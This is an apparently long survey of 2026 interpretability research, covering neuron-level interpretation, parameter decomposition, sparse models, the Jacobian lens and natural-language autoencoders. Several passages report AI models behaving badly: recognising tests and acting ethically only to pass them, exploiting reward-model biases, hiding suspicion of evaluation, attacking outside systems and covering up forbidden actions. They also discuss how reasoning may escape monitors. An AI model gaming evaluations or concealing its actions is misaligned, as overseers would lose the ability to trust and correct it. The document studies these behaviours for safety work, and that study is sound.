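A determined researcher can find a connection between almost any two things. Cats and cars both have V shapes, but so do many objects that presumably don't activate the neuron. The training history is a stricter test, because the intermediate meanings should appear in the right order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. The hypothesis would need a similar history for a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean.

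### How many neurons does a prediction need?

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's MLP layers consist of many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the highest 3% and lowest 3% of its activations. This suggests that researchers can learn most of what a neuron does without explaining its weak activity.

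*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside test of this result, points out that the 7.8% figure omits a shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would have reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The outside team then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

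| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons. Their circuits explain only why the model prefers "are" to "is", while the larger figures cover everything that contributes to predicting a token, including grammar, topic and style. Relatively few neurons can therefore explain one contrast, but fully explaining a single prediction would still take far more neurons than anyone could examine.

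The 2.9% rise in loss is also an average over text. Weak activations could matter more for some rare behaviour and barely change that average. Even a small rise in average loss can mean a large difference in ability, as Gao and colleagues found when they put an SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only certain kinds of token to an expert, the neurons there receive less varied input. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The team has not yet run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

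### Predicting when a neuron is active

Tigges and colleagues worked out what a neuron does by looking at the neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output. They grouped its activations by these connections, so that each group, or mode, corresponds to one computational role. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one far more important than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

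AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. Given only a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, and it would be harder with closely related passages in place of random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, for example, even the description "places in the western United States" might do well, because a random passage is unlikely to mention any of those places.

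A more demanding test removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones a language model predicted, token by token, from the description. The predicted activations undid 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could undo. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions capture more than familiar examples. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

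It is unclear how well these descriptions work on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the writer testingthewaters argues that the choice of text may determine the result, and calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, glitch tokens (rare tokens that make models behave strangely) and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. The lack of such tests is a serious gap because safety researchers care especially about unfamiliar inputs.

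### One neuron for two Johns

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version promotes "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels, where John is the author of the fourth. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if we consider only the text that activates it, and an automated description of that text doesn't mention John. The gate is open only for the neuron's negative activations, so it promotes the name by adding $-w$ to the stream.

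Shone and Dunlap use this example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) to argue that researchers have paid too much attention to what activates neurons. As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, they interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector into the words it makes the model more likely to say. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

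This bears on Bricken and colleagues' argument that training favours polysemantic neurons. In their example, a neuron that fires for either A or B helps by promoting both of the corresponding tokens. If language models relied heavily on such neurons, we would expect many output vectors to promote unrelated tokens together. But a low rate of mixed outputs doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic in the older sense, because the John neuron responds to two unrelated subjects even though its output isn't mixed.

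Shone and Dunlap also address two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first is that some earlier work suggested representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

The other problem was that models seem to spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the explanation is long but still understandable.

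*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Steering models through their neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, but needed no training or labelled examples. Much like SAE latents, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Comparing fine-tuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron, also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

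### What counts as one job?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on where researchers set their thresholds. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each neuron has one role if researchers count only strong activations, but may have several if they also count weak ones. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures, but he says these samples were relatively small.

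Counting poles also makes the result look better. If a neuron's positive activations are about Paris and its negative ones are about tax law, it counts as two poles with one meaning each, although the neuron is polysemantic by the older definition. This may be a reasonable way to count, since later layers can use the sign to distinguish the two cases, but the figure does not mean that 90% of neurons have one meaning.

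Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* reports that one called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but Christopher Potts, the *AxBench* co-author, said it amounts to little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because labelling every neuron would still leave most of their interactions unexplained.

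Two of the four projects also come from the same company, Goodfire, and Cammarata worked on both. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, and Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, reached compatible conclusions with different methods, so the case for using neurons in circuits doesn't depend on Goodfire. But the 90% estimate still relies on Goodfire's work, at least until others repeat the audit, as inneratom-ai plans to do.

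Even if the estimate holds up, a model may have features that no single neuron represents. Llama-3.1-8B uses 28 neurons together to add numbers and months, so someone who labelled each neuron separately could miss the addition. A researcher looking for deception would face the same problem if the model spread it over hundreds of neurons with ordinary labels. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

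### Do the new results contradict the old ratings?

The 2023 ratings were extremely low, both for Bricken and colleagues' small transformer and in OpenAI's automated study of GPT-2. Much of the contrast with 2026 comes from what researchers measured. The older studies asked people or GPT-4 to explain a neuron from examples of its activity, including weak activity. The newer ones focus on strong activations, use agents that can run experiments, and consider how a neuron affects later computation. They also examine much larger models with gated neurons.

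Weak activations can't explain all of it, though. Bricken and colleagues also rated SAE latents over their whole range of activity, and the latents scored far higher. So in that small transformer, neurons were harder to understand than latents. Cammarata's view that smaller networks merely learn broader concepts doesn't easily explain this, since academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean don't obviously belong to any broader concept. Larger language models may have enough neurons to avoid such mixtures.

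The disagreement about InceptionV1 is more direct because it concerns the same neurons and circuit. For GPT-2, researchers could test how much of the improvement comes from better tools rather than better models by having today's agents describe its neurons and scoring the new labels with the original method. If the scores stayed low, the improvement would have to come mostly from the models.

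## What other units have been proposed?

Neurons and SAE latents are both ways of dividing up a model's activations. Some researchers would rather divide up the weights, because these turn one activation into the next. Others have stopped looking for a fixed set of units and instead translate activations into words.

### Splitting up the weights

Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who had helped bring SAEs to language models in 2022, now work on parameter decomposition. This method treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

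- The components add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
- Researchers can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The earlier toy model with three features in two dimensions has an obvious decomposition of this kind. Its matrix is

$$W = w_1 e_1^\top + w_2 e_2^\top + w_3 e_3^\top,$$

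where $e_i$ picks out feature $i$ from the input. When only the first feature is active, the first component is enough. The other two only produce the negative outputs that the ReLU sets to zero, so removing any part of them leaves the answer at (1, 0, 0). The matrix has three components although its rank is only two, which is how the approach can handle superposition. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a matrix, would return at most two.

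Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains the components so that the output stays the same. Each component is as large as the network, so a thousand components for a model with 67 million parameters would contain 67 billion numbers.

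*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces the cost by splitting each weight matrix into much smaller pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A small extra network predicts how important each subcomponent is for the current input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

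$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ always keeps its full strength. One with $g_c = 0$ can end up at any strength, so the output has to be right whether it is there or not. A penalty pushes the $g_c$ towards zero. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, this version also avoids shrinkage and is better at finding the known mechanisms in toy models. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used it on a toy transformer built around an induction head and recovered the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2 small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as golf and basketball.

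These requirements should prevent feature splitting. An SAE can split a feature into near-copies because only one of them has to be active at a time. If a parameter decomposition made two copies of a component, they would add up to twice the original weights. Switching on the unneeded copy would also double the component's effect and change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues made the test stricter by choosing the $r_c$ to do as much damage as possible, instead of at random. They decomposed a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and showed less splitting. The subcomponents also cover attention, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. For example, a pair of subcomponents in one layer's attention weights detects "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". Many attention subcomponents span several heads,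 so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of what they do. The team also used its understanding of the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

In their forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers describe the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. But in a later paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey say that decomposing large models would require vast computing power. They propose decomposing only the weights that handle a chosen kind of input, such as CSS code, and leaving the rest in one large component.

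Qwen-3-8B seems to be the largest model with a published decomposition, but only one of its matrices has been decomposed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models and compared its method with that of Bushnaq and colleagues. A language model was given four examples that activate a component and one that activates a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. On Gemma 2 2B, it was right 62% of the time for the new method and 20% for the older one, the same as guessing. Cao and colleagues ran the older method themselves, and its developers might have got better results. But the gap is large, and Cao and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the older method learning partly from the model's final output, which is a long way from a matrix in the middle of a deep model.

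However, the new method lacks much of what made parameter decomposition distinctive. It learns a sparse dictionary of activations together with the weight components, and each dictionary entry switches one component on or off. It drops the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that researchers can remove unneeded components in any combination, because enforcing these requirements gave mixed or negative results. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a special case of their method. The method may therefore bring back the splitting and absorption that parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid.

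### Training models with few connections

Another way to get readable weights is to train a model with few nonzero weights. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, and colleagues tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, so a researcher can follow all of them. The test model of Korznikov and colleagues instead limited how many neurons could be active.

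The units are the model's own neurons and attention channels, so there is no reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues searched for each circuit by looking for the smallest set of units that could still do a simple task on Python code while every other unit was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. This is close to the kind of algorithm that Olah hoped in 2020 people could read off the weights.

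However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. We also can't infer from a circuit in a sparse model how an existing model does the same task. The team's early answer was to train "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. Yan and colleagues have since tried to find sparse weights inside existing models, but Cao and colleagues consider the interpretability of the results limited.

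### The Jacobian lens

An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, and then someone has to label its latents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids both steps by using the model's vocabulary as the list of possible concepts. For each token, its Jacobian lens (J-lens) finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later.

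Suppose $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it alters the final layer at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. The lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale it, and apply $W_U$, the matrix that normally converts the last layer into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of concepts. The lens works because it averages over texts. A direction might promote "spider" in one text only because of something peculiar to that text, but averaging mostly cancels such effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider".

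An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and treats every layer as if it were the last. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the J-lens on a small Gemma model, using a sentence about "the animal that spins webs". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions together can describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of only a few token directions, usually at most 25, with positive strengths. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, so most of the variation between activations lies outside the directions for words the model might say. *J-Space* warns against reading this figure as 10% of the model's dimensions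 or of its information.

That small part has a large effect on reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, it answered 6. In 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

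The team then compared the J-space with everything outside it. They found a direction for each unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply that step. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part contained roughly 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the team also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

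Many other abilities don't depend on the J-space. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was working on a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The J-lens also showed no character count while the model was continuing a text of fixed width, and swapping numbers did not move the line break. When researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

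### Outside reactions and a better lens

Anthropic published several outside commentaries (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) alongside the paper. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the "global workspace" theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but note that Claude lacks the brain's recurrent activity, a body and lasting memories of events.

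In his commentary, Neel Nanda finds the evidence that models have a kind of working memory convincing, and considers the J-lens a useful but imperfect way to read it. He and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Several worked, including those on reading concepts across languages, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. In questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. The model may simply have represented a step such as "France" and an answer such as "Paris" in similar ways, so that changing one also changed the other. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy. In Claude, swaps of the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is good evidence that similar representations don't explain the results there.

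The lens's design also limits what it can show. It can only show concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every position in the text equal weight, although some positions have very noisy gradients. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding bad groups. The new version also changes how gradients pass back through the model and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, it found unspoken steps more reliably than the original did. It is still restricted to single tokens.

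### Written descriptions

A written description can express ideas that have no single word and no latent. Two months before the J-lens, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of latents with ordinary text. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description of it.
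- The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Both modules are trained to reduce $\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$, where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction. Ordinary gradients work for the reconstructor but not for the verbalizer, because it chooses words one at a time. The verbalizer instead learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions and receives more reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

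Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both on text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They give Claude a passage and ask which features a language model would be using at the end of it. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text, rather than in a private code that the two modules could in theory develop.

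The descriptions have already helped with debugging. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in another language.

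The team also tested the method on a version of the model from the 2025 auditing game. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew about the reward-model biases it was exploiting. Agents with the descriptions occasionally succeeded without seeing any training data. Noqta (2026), a secondary source, puts their success rate at 12–15%, compared with under 3% for other methods. When agents could search the part of the training data that described the biases, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. SAEs didn't reliably help in any setup.

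The descriptions also suggest that models often suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if any of their descriptions mentioned being evaluated. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 4% on internal coding sessions, and the two sessions counted were both about designing evaluations.

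### Can we believe the descriptions?

The verbalizer's descriptions contain some false claims. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims did not fall during training.

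This is to be expected, because the training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. An invented quotation in the right style may help rebuild the activation of a text in that style. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer things from an activation that the original model did not. Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking also shaped the descriptions from the start, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions suggest an answer.

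Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for claims like "the model suspects a test", which interest them most. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, therefore avoids calling even implausible descriptions false. Researchers can partly check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. For the couplet about the rabbit, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model. The model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the description contained something the model used, although this doesn't confirm the description's other claims.

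### Reading contents or explaining computation

In his commentary, Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the J-lens in the first group. In the spider example, the lens shows that the model has computed "spider", and the swap shows that the answer depends on it. Neither shows how the model got from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight. A written description might state the connection, but the verbalizer could have supplied it from facts about spiders it learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method can't reveal the algorithms a model uses, and they checked one of its suggestions with an attribution graph.

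Parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training address the missing steps directly, because their units are parts of the mechanism that performs those steps. A good decomposition would identify the weights that read "spider" and write "eight". But so far these methods have produced complete explanations only for models with a few layers or for circuits that perform tasks such as closing a quotation, while the J-lens and written descriptions already work on commercial versions of Claude.

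The J-space result also suggests that reading the contents of the J-space will miss some computations. Claude breaks lines correctly without the character count entering the J-space, so a harmful habit that had become equally automatic might not appear there either. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. A decomposition of the whole model's weights would have to account for such habits.

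## Should the field still aim for complete understanding?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole computations or focus on less complete methods that already work on large models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems by how much solving them would help artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turn out well.

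One reason was disappointment, since the team saw no sign that the reconstruction error of SAEs would go away, or that models trained to be readable would become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones. Models had also become harder to reverse engineer. They now write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations and use tools, so a single pass through the network explains only a small part of what they do. But newer models had started to behave in ways that mattered for safety, such as recognising when they were being tested, and researchers could study this behaviour directly.

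### A test that stopped working

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the activations from a single pair of prompts, $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{real}}$, and used the difference as a direction for awareness of being tested. They subtracted this direction while the model took the tests:

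$$a' = a - \alpha\,(a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{real}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

SAEs did not beat this simple subtraction, and the researchers' understanding of Sonnet 4.5's internals was very incomplete. Nanda and colleagues take this as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. They also warn that it is hard to tell whether misbehaviour after such an intervention comes from removing the model's awareness of a test or from a side effect. One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

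### Proxy tasks

The DeepMind team recommends choosing a long-term goal, then finding a task on current models that would show progress towards it. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the task could be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. The team also recommends that researchers start with simple methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail.

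The recommendation grew out of the team's experience with SAEs. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve reconstruction scores. Lower error was clearly better, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned much more from its failed attempt to beat ordinary probes with SAEs on unfamiliar data.

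Success on a task can also be misleading. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every carefully planned deception. They therefore advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

Critics of this approach object that people can rarely predict the uses of a basic discovery, so choosing projects by their expected benefits may rule out the most important ones. The DeepMind team does leave room for curiosity, but it aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks, after which a researcher should find a task that can test the new idea or move on. Two weeks is enough to notice something strange in a model, but it seems very short for developing a new kind of unit. Work on parameter decomposition,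 for instance, has taken years, and the method is still hard to apply to large models.

### Anthropic changes direction

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Amodei had earlier compared the goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought the field was on the right track. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

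Lindsey bases much of the case on growing need. One worry is that models will become harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It also needs to investigate real incidents in which models have attacked outside computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

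This is a good reason to work on tools that read activations, but it doesn't show that approximate tools will be reliable enough. Investigators can now check such a tool partly by comparing its output with the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, they will need the tool more and have fewer ways to tell when it is wrong.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the original goal of fully understanding networks in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two main arguments for it.

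The first concerns diagnosis. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values, but each run gives little information and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when outward behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a model is honest or is scheming against its developers.

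Gao's second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the fault disappears.

The debugger argument supports detailed but not necessarily complete understanding, since a programmer can fix a fault without knowing the rest of the program. One commenter on Gao's essay makes a similar point. The argument about future models depends on which findings carry over to them. An algorithm might, since induction heads have appeared in many models, but a list of neuron labels probably won't, because the next model will have different neurons. Gao's argument therefore supports finding general mechanisms more than it supports labelling every part of one network.

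### Can ambitious work measure its progress?

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs regular feedback, but would measure the quality of the explanations themselves. One test replaces a model's activations with those predicted from written explanations. If the explanations are complete, the model should perform as well as before. Goodfire's researchers have since tried this test on neurons.

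Another test, causal scrubbing, replaces an activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent under the explanation. For example, if a neuron records only whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark, replacing its activation with one from any other text with the same kind of mark should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the neuron carries information missing from the explanation.

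Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to start with easier tests and make them harder over time. He sees progress since the 2022 name-completion circuit, whose attention heads have 1,664 channels in total. The weight-sparse models use roughly half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks that Gao considers about as complex.

The newer test of faithfulness is also stricter. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages over similar sentences about names, which can still contain the information that a name should come next. Gao's team used averages over all kinds of training text, which remove that information. The comparison still favours the new circuits, as Gao acknowledges, because they come from models trained to be readable. Randomly chosen neurons in those models are also much harder to understand than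 the ones in the published circuits.

Gao hopes to produce a fully readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and then use what researchers learn to build a readable GPT-2. This would be a useful test of the programme because it would show whether understanding one model makes the next easier to understand.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems may not compress into mechanisms short enough for people to understand. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes a general version of this objection, in which faithful explanations grow with the complexity of a system until they are useless.

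Potts replies that biologists are not discouraged by the difficulty of understanding living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is convincing about experiments, since researchers can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change any weight, which nobody can do with a living brain. But access to every part doesn't guarantee a short explanation, and although people designed the training process, they didn't design the procedure that it produced.

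Some of the information a model stores can't be compressed much. Suppose a model has memorised the birth dates of a million people, spread evenly over a century. Each date takes about 15 bits to specify, so any complete account of the model's answers needs around 2 megabytes just for the dates. But the mechanism that looks them up could be simple. So the sceptics' argument is stronger if the mechanisms are numerous and irregular than if a model merely stores many facts. The evidence so far gives the sceptics some support, because in every ordinary model family that inneratom-ai tested, larger models needed more neurons to make a prediction.

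Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues that researchers can study a network directly without first having to untangle it.

A commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is impossible even if researchers have unlimited time for each question. To be certain of an answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model could change it, which again requires knowing the whole model. Researchers might still be able to make strong but uncertain arguments, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the correct answer make this difficult. A second commenter asks whether explanations might each hold for one kind of input without ever combining into an explanation of the whole model.

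These doubts matter more for the guarantees about every input that Olah hoped for than for finding a particular fault. In August 2025, Potts could not name a real success for interpretability in AI safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely flattering that year, and as far as is publicly known, developers found and corrected this without analyzing its circuits. Interpretability has had successes since then. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written descriptions of activations to diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

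### What an intervention proves

The dispute is partly about how much evidence an explanation needs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to distinguish several claims that researchers often conflate. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, scientists can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

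If changing a component changes the output, the component is causally relevant, but this doesn't establish what it does. Suppose removing a component makes the model in the Dallas example less likely to answer "Austin". The component might represent Texas, promote the names of capitals in general, or keep the activations at a normal size. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the proposed operation and predict what else should and shouldn't change. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California was such a test, because the answer should change to "Sacramento" only if the component represents the state.

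The size of an effect can mislead as well. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. Head B normally adds nothing, but adds 2 points if A is missing. The results would be:

| Heads removed | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 3 |

Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that A matters little and B not at all. Removing a component can also make it seem more important than it is. When scientists temporarily silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds immediately stop singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same region, they recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so it exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Setting a neuron to zero could similarly disturb later layers that rarely receive that value.

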